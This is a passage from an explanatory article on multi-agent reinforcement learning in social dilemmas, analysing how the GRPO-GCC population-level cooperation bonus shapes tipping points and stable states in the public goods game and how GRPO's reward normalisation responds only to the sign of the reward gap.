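# Global constraints that reshape incentives in multi-agent learning: can a population-level signal steer decentralised agents toward cooperation?

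## The dilemma, the learners and the two outcomes to be avoided

In a social dilemma, every participant has a reason to act selfishly, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) give fisheries, the atmosphere and public infrastructure as examples in *Collective cooperative intelligence*. In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, called agents, adjust their behaviour by trial and error in the same environment. When that environment is a social dilemma and each agent learns only from its own reward, the agents tend to end up defecting, or taking the selfish option.

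One proposed remedy is a population-level signal, which is a quantity computed over all agents, such as the share who cooperate, that enters every agent's reward. The best-known recent case, GRPO-GCC, gives cooperators a bonus that is largest when half the population cooperates and falls to zero when nobody or everybody does. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) say that it prevents collapse into "either universal defection or unconditional cooperation". Game theory and the behaviour of learning agents determine whether both outcomes are failures and whether such a signal can steer agents away from them.

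### The public goods game

Each of five players has one unit and can put it into a common pot (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The pot is then multiplied by r, the enhancement factor, and all five players split it equally, including the defectors.

Take r = 4. One contributed unit becomes four, and each player receives 0.8 of it. The giver has paid 1 and got 0.8 back, a loss of 0.2, while the other four players have gained 3.2 between them. A player's net result for the round depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four contribute:

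| Other contributors | Player cooperates | Player defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

In every row, a player earns 0.2 more by defecting than by cooperating. But if all five defect, they get nothing, whereas they would get 3 each if all contributed. The reward gap, meaning the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting, is r/5 − 1 whatever the others do, so it is negative whenever r is below 5. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) treats this game as the null model for research on human cooperation, the baseline to which other models add punishment, reward or tolerance.

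Much of the work on learning agents uses a version of the game on a lattice, a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours, and its payoff is the sum over the five groups. A cooperator contributes 1 to each group, so 5 in all. An agent that switches from defection to cooperation gets back r in total from its own contributions, so its payoff changes by r − 5, or −1 at r = 4. At that value, each agent earns 15 if everyone cooperates, and a single defector among cooperators earns 16. A single cooperator among defectors earns −1, while the twelve agents who share a group with it earn 16 between them.

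The lattice matters a lot when agents learn by copying neighbours who earn more. Suppose a straight frontier separates a region of cooperators from a region of defectors, again at r = 4. A cooperator on the frontier earns 9.4, because most of its groups are full of cooperators, and the defector facing it earns 5.6, so an imitator would switch to cooperation. Deep inside the cooperative region, however, a lone defector earns 16 and the cooperators beside it earn 13.4, so defection spreads from there. Perc and colleagues report that, in simulations with moderately noisy imitation, cooperators survive once r exceeds 3.74, well below 5, but eliminate defectors only above 5.49.

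An agent that switches to cooperation still lowers its own payoff by 5 − r, wherever it is and whoever its neighbours are. The frontier therefore doesn't help an agent that learns by comparing its own two options with everyone else's behaviour held fixed.

### Equilibrium, stability and the replicator equation

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In a single round with r below 5, the only Nash equilibrium is universal defection. García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that static solutions of this kind don't describe how a population reaches an equilibrium, or whether it does. Describing that requires an equation of motion.

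The usual choice is the replicator equation. Write g for the cooperation rate, the share of the population that cooperates, and Δ(g) for the reward gap when that share is g. Then

dg/dt = g(1 − g) Δ(g).

The strategy that earns more becomes more common, at a speed proportional to how much more it earns. The factor g(1 − g) appears because a change requires an agent of one type to copy an agent of the other. This assumes the well-mixed approximation, which Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) describe in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*. Each agent's groupmates are a random sample from a very large population, so only g matters, not who stands next to whom.

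In the plain game at r = 4, the gap is −0.2 at every g. A population that starts with half its members cooperating falls to 12% cooperators after ten units of time and 2% after twenty. Adding a reward for cooperators can change this outcome. If each cooperator received an extra 0.4g, the gap would be −0.2 + 0.4g, which is negative when g is below one half and positive when it is above. One half would then be a tipping point, below which cooperation dies out and above which it takes over. If the extra reward were instead 0.4(1 − g), which shrinks as cooperators become more common, the gap would be 0.2 − 0.4g. Cooperation would then rise from below one half and fall from above it, making one half a stable state to which the population returns after a small disturbance.

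Stability therefore depends almost entirely on the sign of Δ. The population has a stable state where Δ falls through zero as g increases, and a tipping point where Δ rises through zero. Universal defection is stable if Δ is negative near g = 0, and universal cooperation is stable if Δ is positive near g = 1.

A mixture of contributors and free-riders can be stable without an outside bonus if the good has diminishing returns. Perc and colleagues note in their 2013 review that a well-mixed population can settle on such a mixture when the cost is constant and the benefit levels off as contributions grow. Contributions fall to zero in the public goods game above because its benefit is linear, so the last contribution is worth as much as the first.

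An equation about strategies spreading through a population can also describe agents that learn individually. Barfuss and colleagues explain that a population with some mix of types corresponds to one agent with some mix of actions. In this interpretation, g is the probability that a typical agent cooperates, and the equation describes how that probability shifts in favour of whichever action has the higher payoff. This idealisation averages away the noise of real learning and works best in simple games.

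### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that gives its probability of each action) to collect more reward over time. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the algorithms into two families. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action will bring and favour the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, the standard example, the agent updates its estimate for the action it just took by moving it a fraction of the way toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Policy-based methods adjust the action probabilities directly, usually by changing the weights of a neural network.

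Reinforcement learning requires less information than imitation because an agent needs to know only its own reward, not what its neighbours earned. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) consider it often unrealistic to require that imitators know their neighbours' earnings.

But the reward also depends on everyone else. Suppose an agent defects while its four groupmates cooperate, and receives 3.2. If two of the groupmates later learn to defect as well, the same action brings only 1.6. To the agent, defection seems half as good as before, although the rules haven't changed. Each groupmate that switches changes the agent's reward by 0.8, four times the 0.2 difference that the agent's own choice makes. Defecting therefore always pays more than cooperating would, but the advantage is small relative to the noise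 from the other agents' choices.

This is called non-stationarity. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy, under certain conditions, when a single agent learns in a stationary environment. Other learners break that assumption, and Du and colleagues report that independent learners perform worse when they ignore the shift. The effect is stronger when agents know less about each other's policies, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026). A bonus that depends on g adds another source of non-stationarity, because g consists of the other agents' choices.

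Reward learners may not always defect when r is below 5. In lattice simulations by Zheng and colleagues, Q-learners that could observe their neighbours' choices needed a considerably lower enhancement factor to sustain cooperation than imitators did. Cooperation was strongest when the agents gave weight to past experience and future reward. These agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and could respond to what they saw, so they were not playing the one-round game in the table.

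### What "decentralised" can mean

Each agent in a system may have its own reward, its own observations or its own policy. A system can have any one of these without the others, and papers use "decentralised" for quite different combinations.

The model in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) is at one end, where all of it is private. On a ring of 64 patches, 448 cooperators produce a resource that they and 192 defectors consume. The types are fixed, and each agent learns only where to move. It sees its own patch and the two beside it, keeps its own table of estimates, and learns from its own payoff. Learning made the population worse off. Total welfare was 2,199 when the agents moved at random, 1,977 when both types learned at the same rate, and 1,759 when only the cooperators learned, because agents crowded around the same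 rich patches. Much of the loss disappeared when Zhang and Zhao penalised each agent, during learning, for the crowding it imposed on others. This changed only the reward, and the agents' observations and tables stayed private.

In lattice studies with neural networks, agents tend to share a policy or information used in training. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPPO-LCR*, object that PPO, a widely used policy-based algorithm, treats agents as independent learners and ignores the coupling between their payoffs when it estimates how good a situation is. They use a multi-agent version, in which that estimate can draw on information about the whole population during training while each agent still acts on what it sees. In GRPO-GCC, agents have local observations but share a single policy network.

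A population-level signal makes each agent's reward less private by design, because someone has to count the cooperators and send the total to the agents. The agents can still be decentralised in what they observe and how they decide, which is what makes the question of steering them interesting.

### Universal defection as a trap

At r = 4, every agent gets 0 under universal defection, compared with 3 under universal cooperation, or 15 on the lattice. Universal defection is a trap because any agent that switches to cooperation alone takes a loss. It is also slow to escape, because the factor g(1 − g) in the replicator equation is close to zero when almost everyone defects, as it is when almost everyone cooperates. If a new incentive reversed the payoff gap from −0.2 to +0.2, cooperation would take about 11 units of time to rise from 10% to one half, and about 35 if it started from one cooperator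 in a thousand. If it started from exactly zero, it would never rise, because there would be no cooperators to copy.

Learning agents do slightly better here. They usually keep a little random exploration, so some of them still try cooperation occasionally. But as long as the gap is negative, an agent gets a lower reward each time it cooperates than it would have got by defecting, so it learns to stop.

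### Universal cooperation and unconditional cooperation

The other outcome that GRPO-GCC is meant to prevent is harder to judge, because the phrase can refer to either of two things.

The average payoff rises with the share of cooperators, g, and is highest when everyone cooperates (g = 1), counting only the game's own payoffs and leaving out any bonus. Each contributed unit adds r − 1 to the total, so the average payoff on the lattice is 5(r − 1)g, or 15g at r = 4, however the cooperators are arranged.

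Unconditional cooperation is the strategy of cooperating whatever the others do. A population can cooperate universally without any agent using this strategy. If everyone plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, all agents cooperate in every round but would retaliate if a defector appeared. Conversely, a population that is half unconditional cooperators and half defectors is far from universal cooperation.

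A well-known argument that unconditional cooperation is fragile comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game related to the public goods game. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector whose partner cooperates and gets 0. In a population of pure defectors, tit-for-tat players lose only the first round to each defector and do well with one another, so they can spread. Once they have taken over, an unconditional cooperator earns the same as everyone else. Selection neither favours nor opposes it, so its descendants can multiply by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. A defector that then arrives averages 1 per round against tit-for-tat and 5 against unconditional cooperators, so it beats the 3 that the others are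 getting once unconditional cooperators make up more than half the population. Defection spreads and the cycle starts again.

Unconditional cooperators may spread among tit-for-tat players even without drift. If keeping track of what the partner did slightly lowers tit-for-tat's payoff, unconditional cooperators have a direct advantage. Mistakes also favour them, because one accidental defection sets two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other, while an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating.

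The original work on these cycles is *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005). In its model, cooperation collapses and recovers as the population moves from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back. On average, however, the population can spend practically all of its time at tit-for-tat.

Later results show that the outcome depends heavily on which reciprocating strategy is present. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, added mistakes to the game and let new strategies appear only rarely. With the same three strategies, the population ended up entirely at defection. They then replaced tit-for-tat with win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If such a player defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a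 good payoff and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less and can't spread by random drift. With weak enough selection, cooperation prevailed whenever its benefit was more than three times its cost, and with all four strategies present the threshold fell to two.

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) gives more direct evidence that unconditional cooperators undermine cooperation. In its model with rare mutation, replacing them with a second copy of the defectors produced high levels of cooperation. More frequent mutation helped a forgiving version of tit-for-tat resist the drift. García and Traulsen caution that the three-strategy model leaves out other strategies that respond to the partner's last move, and that including them lowers cooperation by a modest but noticeable amount.

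The results above are for pairs, but *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* finds something similar for groups playing a repeated public goods game. Tit-for-tat can keep defectors out if the expected number of rounds is high enough, yet under selection and mutation the population still swings between cooperation and defection.

The argument needs repeated play and agents whose choices depend on what others did before. In a single round with no information about the others, there are no reciprocators for drift to erode. Every cooperator is unconditional, and defectors beat cooperators by 0.2 from the start. Learning agents on a lattice could in principle meet the conditions, since they face the same neighbours repeatedly and their policies can respond to them. Something like drift might occur there too, because a network that hasn't met a defector for a long time gets no reward for being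 able to respond to one. This is a guess by analogy, and the evolutionary models don't establish it.

Even where the argument applies, it counts only against unconditional cooperators, and the cooperation rate g does not distinguish them from agents that would retaliate at the first defection. A population made up entirely of either kind can have g = 1, so a bonus computed from g would reward both equally. Holding the population at g = 0.9 to guard against fragility would lower each agent's average payoff from 15 to 13.5, and would not in itself make the remaining cooperators any less exploitable.

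## The bonus that peaks when half the population cooperates

GRPO-GCC combines GRPO, the algorithm that adjusts the agents' policy network, with a global cooperation constraint (GCC), a rule that changes their rewards. The constraint's effect on incentives follows from the game's payoffs, whatever algorithm the agents use to learn.

Write Π for an agent's total payoff from its five groups. Yang and colleagues leave a defector's reward at Π and set a cooperator's reward to

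Π × [1 + ρg(1 − g)].

Here g is the cooperation rate over the whole lattice, and ρ is the incentive strength, which the designer chooses. The product g(1 − g) is zero when g is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when g is one half. With ρ = 1, the value used in most of the experiments, the rule multiplies a cooperator's payoff by 1.25 when half the population cooperates, by 1.09 when 10% or 90% do, and by 1 when none or all do. The rule is a percentage bonus that is the same for every cooperator on the lattice and, despite its name, doesn't forbid or limit any action.

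Yang and colleagues take the idea from collective institutions that regulate themselves, such as the Paris climate agreement, their main example. They argue that incentives should be strong at intermediate levels of cooperation and weak at the extremes, which creates a "self-regulating feedback loop that sustains system balance". As cooperation spreads past the halfway point, the bonus percentage shrinks and some agents find it worthwhile to defect again. The researchers expect this to keep the population away from both extremes.

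This reasoning is easier to follow when nearly everyone cooperates, because a shrinking bonus can then allow defection to return. It is less clear how cooperation would get started if the bonus vanishes when nearly everyone defects.

### The reward gap

The reward gap can settle this, and it takes only a short calculation from the published payoffs. Under the well-mixed approximation, each of an agent's five groups contains, on average, 4g cooperators among its four other members. A defector gets r/5 from each of them in each group, which comes to 4rg. A cooperator also gets r back from its own five contributions and pays 5 for them, so it earns r(1 + 4g) − 5 before the bonus. Multiplying that by 1 + ρg(1 − g) and subtracting the defector's reward gives

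Δ(g) = (r − 5) + ρg(1 − g)[r(1 + 4g) − 5].

The first term is the payoff gap without the bonus. The second is the bonus, which is the percentage times the average cooperator's payoff. For example, at r = 4, ρ = 1 and g = 0.5, a cooperator earns 7 and a defector 8 before the bonus. The bonus adds 1.75 to the cooperator's payoff, so cooperating pays 0.75 more than defecting.

At ρ = 1 the gap takes these values:

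| Cooperation rate g | Δ at r = 3.6 | Δ at r = 4.0 | Δ at r = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.40 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.10 | −1.40 | −0.95 | −0.27 |
| 0.25 | −0.99 | −0.44 | +0.39 |
| 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.75 | +1.80 |
| 0.75 | +0.36 | +1.06 | +2.11 |
| 0.90 | −0.36 | +0.21 | +1.05 |
| 1 | −1.40 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

The bonus percentage peaks when half the population cooperates, but the amount a cooperator receives peaks at a higher level of cooperation, because payoffs rise as more agents cooperate. At r = 4, the amount is 1.75 when half cooperate and reaches its maximum of about 2.15 when 68% cooperate.

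### Neither extreme changes

The first and last entries in each column both equal r − 5, regardless of ρ. When r is below 5, the gap is therefore negative near g = 0, which makes universal defection stable, and near g = 1, which makes universal cooperation unstable.

This doesn't depend on the well-mixed approximation. Suppose all 40,000 agents on Yang and colleagues' 200 × 200 lattice defect, and then one switches to cooperation. Without the bonus, the lone cooperator earns r − 5, or −1 at r = 4. The cooperation rate is now 1 in 40,000, so at ρ = 1 the bonus multiplies the −1 by about 1.000025, which leaves the agent very slightly worse off. Universal defection is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium for every ρ, meaning that an agent that deviates alone always loses by it.

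Now suppose that all the agents cooperate. The bonus is zero because g is 1, so an agent that switches to defection gains 5 − r, as in the plain game. Universal cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium.

For r below 5, the bonus doesn't change the stability of either extreme, so universal defection remains stable and universal cooperation remains unstable, as in the original dilemma. Above r = 5, cooperating gives the higher payoff at every g even without a bonus. Universal cooperation is then the only stable state, and the "constraint" does nothing to prevent it.

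Changing the shape of the percentage bonus would not fix the lower end, even if the bonus were largest when cooperators are rare. A lone cooperator has a negative payoff, and multiplying a negative number by anything above 1 makes it more negative. To dislodge universal defection, a bonus has to add more than 5 − r to the lone cooperator's reward.

### A tipping point and a stable mixture

The bonus affects incentives when some, but not all, of the population cooperates. The gap is a cubic function of g, so it can cross zero at most three times. For r below 5, one crossing is always at a negative g, which is impossible for a population, so at most two lie between 0 and 1. If there are two, the lower one is a tipping point and the upper one is a stable state.

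The table below gives the two crossings for ρ = 1. Its last two columns show the average payoff from the game, excluding the bonus.

| r | Tipping point | Upper stable state | Average payoff there | Average payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 11.0 | 13 |
| 4.0 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 13.8 | 15 |
| 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 17.6 | 18 |

At r = 4, a population that starts with fewer than 34% cooperators falls to universal defection, and one that starts with more settles at 92%. A population that starts at 100% falls to 92% because the first defectors gain, and others follow until the rising bonus cancels the advantage of defecting.

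In the plain game, universal defection is the only stable state. With the bonus, the population can end up in either of two states, depending on where it starts. This is a large change, but it differs from the one the rationale describes.

### Starting from one half

An even split is a natural starting point for a simulation. From there, cooperation rises if Δ(½) is positive, that is, if

(r − 5) + (ρ/4)(3r − 5) > 0.

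Solving for r gives

r > (5 + 5ρ/4) / (1 + 3ρ/4).

At ρ = 1 the right-hand side is 6.25/1.75, or about 3.57. Yang and colleagues report that cooperation first appears in the simulations between r = 3.5 and r = 3.6.

The stable mixture also exists at slightly lower values of r, down to about 3.36. Between 3.36 and 3.57, a population can sustain a high level of cooperation but won't reach it from an even split. At r = 3.5, for instance, the tipping point is 0.54 and the stable state is 0.81. A researcher who started every run from an even split would find no cooperation at r = 3.5 and might wrongly conclude that the incentive can't support any.

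Chance also matters when a population starts near the tipping point. At r = 3.6, an even split is only 1.4 percentage points above the tipping point. If each of 40,000 agents starts as a cooperator with probability one half, the initial cooperation rate typically varies by about a quarter of a point, too little to push it below the tipping point. On a 20 × 20 lattice it varies by about 2.5 points, and roughly three starts in ten would fall below.

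Because there are two stable states, the population's history also matters. If a population has settled at 92% cooperation with r = 4, and r then drops to 3.3 for long enough, the upper state disappears and cooperation collapses. When r returns to 4, the upper state exists again, but cooperation is now near zero and below the tipping point, so it stays there.

### What neighbours change

All of this treats every agent as average. On a lattice an agent's gap depends on its own surroundings. Let K be the number of other cooperators in its five groups, counting an agent again for each group that the two share, so that K runs from 0 to 20. The gap for that agent is

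(r − 5) + ρg(1 − g)[r(1 + K/5) − 5].

The average of K over all agents is 20g however the cooperators are arranged, so the average gap on the lattice matches the well-mixed formula. But the gap can vary widely between agents. Yang and colleagues often start with defectors filling the upper half of the grid and cooperators the lower half. At r = 4 and ρ = 1, the average gap is then +0.75. The gap is +2.75 deep in the cooperative half. It is −1.25 deep in the other half, because an agent that cooperated there would be the only cooperator in its groups and the bonus would enlarge its losses.

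Whether cooperation spreads next depends on the agents at the frontier. A cooperator there has a gap of +1.35 and a defector facing it has a gap of +0.15, so both do better by cooperating. If agents chose the better of their two options, the cooperative region would begin to advance row by row. At r = 3.6 the frontier defector's gap is −0.49 and the frontier wouldn't move, even though cooperation climbs to 85% in the well-mixed calculation.

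The well-mixed values are therefore a reasonable guide only if learning scatters cooperators and defectors across the grid before the initial boundary between them matters. Yang and colleagues report that this boundary dissolves from the first iteration onward.

### What a stronger incentive does

Yang and colleagues tried six values of ρ. For each of them, the formulas above give the enhancement factor at which cooperation rises from an even split, and the two crossings at r = 4:

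| ρ | r needed from an even split | Tipping point at r = 4 | Stable state at r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.77 | none | none |
| 0.3 | 4.39 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 4.09 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

A weak incentive does not change the outcome. At r = 4, the gap is negative everywhere until ρ reaches a threshold of about 0.47, so universal defection remains the only stable state below that value. At r = 3.6, the threshold is about 0.77. Past the threshold, a larger ρ lowers the tipping point and raises the stable state above it. At r = 3.6, raising ρ from 1 to 2 lowers the tipping point from 0.49 to 0.32 and raises the stable state from 0.85 to 0.94. At ρ = 10, the tipping point is 0.17 and the stable state is 0.99.

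When cooperation is nearly universal, the share of agents that still defect is approximately (5 − r)/[5ρ(r − 1)], so doubling ρ roughly halves it. Increasing ρ therefore promotes cooperation, but it works against the rule's stated purpose if the aim is to stop the population short of universal cooperation.

The lower end is less responsive. The bonus helps only if the average cooperator has a positive payoff, which requires

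g > (5 − r)/(4r).

This limit is a cooperation rate of 6% at r = 4, 10% at r = 3.6 and 17% at r = 3. Below it, the bonus discourages cooperation, and a larger ρ does so more strongly. For example, at r = 3.6 with 5% cooperators, an average cooperator earns −0.68 before the bonus, and setting ρ = 10 changes the gap from −1.40 in the plain game to −1.72. The tipping point approaches the limit as ρ grows but never reaches it, so no incentive of this form can move a population that starts below the limit toward cooperation.

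On the lattice, the same problem affects individual agents at any cooperation rate. A cooperator surrounded by defectors loses 1 at r = 4 in the plain game. When half the population cooperates, that cooperator loses 1.25 with ρ = 1 and 3.5 with ρ = 10. One cooperating neighbour, beside it or diagonal to it, lifts its payoff above zero at r = 4, so the problem affects isolated cooperators, not small clusters.

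Adding the same constant to everyone's payoff doesn't change an ordinary game, because only differences between payoffs matter, but it does change a game with a percentage bonus. Yang and colleagues count a contribution as a cost of 1 and count nothing for keeping the unit. If a defector's payoff instead included the five units it keeps, and a cooperator's payoff were simply its share of the pots, everyone's payoff would rise by 5. The game without the bonus would be the same dilemma. But cooperators' payoffs could no longer be negative, and with the bonus at r = 4 and ρ = 1, the tipping point would drop from 0.34 to 0.18, with the stable state at 0.94. Universal defection would remain stable on a large lattice, since the percentage is still almost zero for a lone cooperator. A designer who uses such a rule is therefore choosing both a value of ρ and a zero point for payoffs, which can matter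 just as much.

### Public goods with S-shaped returns

A tipping point with a stable mixture above it is familiar in theoretical biology, where it arises without any outside bonus. It appears when the returns to contributing are S-shaped, meaning that each additional contribution to a group adds more than the previous one at first, and less later on. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* treats S-shaped returns as the realistic case. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, knew of no linear public good outside artificial laboratory games. Their examples of nonlinear public goods include enzymes that microbes secrete and cooperative hunting.

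The simplest S is a step. In a three-player game that Archetti and Scheuring review, everyone receives a benefit b if at least two players contribute, and each contributor pays c. A player's contribution makes a difference only if exactly one of the other two contributes, which has probability 2g(1 − g) in a well-mixed population. The reward gap is therefore

2bg(1 − g) − c.

The factor g(1 − g), which Yang and colleagues chose for their bonus, also appears in this game in the chance that a contribution is decisive. When c is less than half of b, the gap is zero at two values of g, ½ ± ½√(1 − 2c/b). The smaller value is the tipping point, and the larger is the stable mixture.

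With c = 1 and b = 3.5, the gap at the two extremes is −1 and the hump adds 1.75 at one half, the same as for GCC at r = 4 and ρ = 1. The gap crosses zero at 0.17 and 0.83, equally far from one half. Under GCC it crosses at 0.34 and 0.92, because the GCC bonus is a share of a payoff that grows with g. Cooperation is therefore harder to start under GCC but settles at a higher level.

The pattern doesn't depend on having three players or a sharp step. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, list what a player would gain by switching to cooperation for each possible number of other cooperators in its group. In a well-mixed population, the reward gap is a weighted average of that list, of a kind that can't change sign more often than the list does. If the gains rise and then fall and are negative at both ends, and the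 gap is positive at its peak, there is exactly one tipping point and one stable mixture above it. S-shaped benefits with a constant cost of contributing produce such a list if the cost is high enough to make both ends negative and low enough to leave the peak positive.

Both halves of the S are needed to get a tipping point and a stable mixture together. In *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024), the multiplication factor changes linearly with the number of contributors in the group. If it increases, there can be a tipping point between universal defection and universal cooperation. If it decreases, there can be a stable mixture, but the two never occur together. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for games of a single size in which each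 further contributor adds a fixed proportion more, or less, than the one before. The paper does get both by mixing two-player and three-player games, one with accelerating returns and the other with diminishing returns. But the order can then be the opposite of GCC's, with the stable mixture below the tipping point and universal cooperation stable above it.

Some of these results also hold outside well-mixed populations. Archetti (2014), in *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, modelled cells that share a molecule with other cells within its diffusion range. When the benefit was S-shaped, producers and non-producers coexisted under a wide range of conditions, and exactly how the molecule spread made little difference. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) lets each individual choose how much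 to contribute instead of whether to contribute. It again finds up to two candidate resting points, whose position depends on the threshold and the ratio of benefit to cost.

GCC differs from a public goods game with S-shaped benefits when everyone defects or everyone cooperates. *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods* (Archetti, 2018) describes how the stable outcomes of such a game change as the cost of contributing falls. At first only universal defection is stable. Then a mixture of cooperators and defectors also becomes stable. At lower costs, either universal cooperation becomes stable too, or universal defection stops being stable and the population reaches the mixture from any starting point. When the cost is low enough, everyone contributes. These later stages are possible because even the first or last contribution to a group has some benefit, which a low enough cost will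 not outweigh. The GCC bonus is exactly zero at both extremes, so raising ρ never moves the population past the second stage.

The two kinds of mixture also differ in how much they benefit the population. In a threshold game, contributions beyond the threshold are wasted, so the average payoff is highest when some players don't contribute. Archetti and Scheuring show that the stable mixture can come close to that maximum. GCC changes the agents' rewards but leaves the good linear, so each agent that still defects at the upper stable state lowers the population's total payoff by 15 at r = 4, the same as without the bonus.

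## How a learning agent turns the signal into behaviour

A positive reward gap favours cooperation, but the learning algorithm determines how strongly agents respond to the gap. GRPO-GCC uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a language model on mathematics. GRPO replaces PPO's separate value-estimating network with the average reward of several answers to the same question.

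### One training step

On the lattice, an agent's surroundings play the part of the question and its possible actions play the part of the answers. In each iteration, every agent goes through these steps:

1. The policy network takes in the agent's surroundings and gives a probability of cooperating. The algorithm draws eight candidate actions with that probability, perhaps three to cooperate and five to defect.
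2. It works out the reward the agent would get from each candidate, including the GCC bonus if the candidate is to cooperate.
3. It subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each one and divides by their standard deviation, which gives each candidate a normalised score.
4. It adjusts the network to make candidates with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Clipping limits the step: a candidate earns no further credit once its probability has moved 20% in the favoured direction.
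5. It subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy. The penalty is 0.04 times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Yang and colleagues make three such adjustments per iteration. The clip and the penalty have no effect on the first, because the policy hasn't yet moved. Their published algorithm resets the reference policy to the current one after every iteration, so the penalty slows changes in the agents' behaviour but doesn't keep it close to where it started.

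### Only the sign of the reward gap counts

Let p be the share of an agent's eight candidates that cooperate. If the agent's surroundings stay fixed, every cooperative candidate gets the same reward, and every defecting candidate gets Δ less. The cooperative reward then lies (1 − p)Δ from the mean, and the standard deviation is |Δ|√(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives the normalised score of cooperating:

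(1 − p)Δ / [|Δ|√(p(1 − p))] = sign(Δ)·√((1 − p)/p).

The score of defecting is −sign(Δ)·√(p/(1 − p)). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same square roots for language-model answers that a checker marks right or wrong. The same square roots apply here because normalisation turns any two reward levels into the same pair of scores.

The size of the payoff gap between cooperating and defecting cancels out of the score. When half the population cooperates and ρ = 1, cooperating yields a payoff 0.05 higher than defecting at r = 3.6 and 1.80 higher at r = 4.6, but an agent with four cooperative candidates gives them a score of +1 in both games. Raising ρ to 10 at r = 3.6 increases the gap to 13.1 and leaves the score at +1. A larger bonus can therefore change what an agent learns only if it changes which action has the higher payoff.

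The more evenly the samples split between successes and failures, the larger the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that its size is √(k(G − k))/G for k successes among G samples. For a choice between two actions, this is the size of the update to the log-odds of cooperating, before it is multiplied by the learning rate. The values below are for an agent that would gain by cooperating, and every sign reverses for an agent that would lose.

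| Cooperative candidates out of 8 | Score of cooperating | Score of defecting | Push toward cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | none | none | 0 |

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without this step when rewards are noisy and close together, because leaving it out preserves the true scale of the differences. On the lattice, the push from an even split of candidates would then be 0.0125 at r = 3.6 and 0.45 at r = 4.6, instead of 0.5 at both. Training would still remove some of that difference, because Yang and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by their recent typical size.

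A learner that follows only the sign of the gap should respond abruptly to the enhancement factor. Without a bonus, the gap is r − 5 for every agent, so agents trained with GRPO should learn to defect as firmly at r = 4.9 as at r = 3. Yang and colleagues found 0% cooperation below r = 5 and 100% above it in their tuning runs without the bonus. Their 50 repeated runs were less clear-cut. The 95% confidence interval for the cooperation rate at r = 5.1 was 61% to 92%, which the sign rule alone doesn't explain.

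Yang and colleagues chose the number of candidates, the number of adjustments and the penalty weight by comparing cooperation rates at r = 5, the only value at which the rates differed between settings. But at exactly r = 5 the two actions earn the same reward, so those differences may be due more to chance than to the settings.

The tipping point and the stable state depend only on where Δ changes sign, so in a well-mixed population they are the same for GRPO agents as under the replicator equation. But at r = 4 and ρ = 1, a population that follows the replicator equation slows down as it nears the stable state at 92% cooperation, because the gap shrinks. GRPO agents keep moving at much the same speed until they pass 92%, then turn back, so they will tend to hover around the stable state.

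On a lattice, whether an agent earns more by cooperating can also depend on its neighbourhood. In a random half-and-half mix at r = 4 and ρ = 1, about 88% of agents would earn more by cooperating. The other 12% would not, because they have too few cooperators around them. An agent that stands to gain a lot has no more effect on the network than one that stands to gain almost nothing.

### When all eight candidates agree

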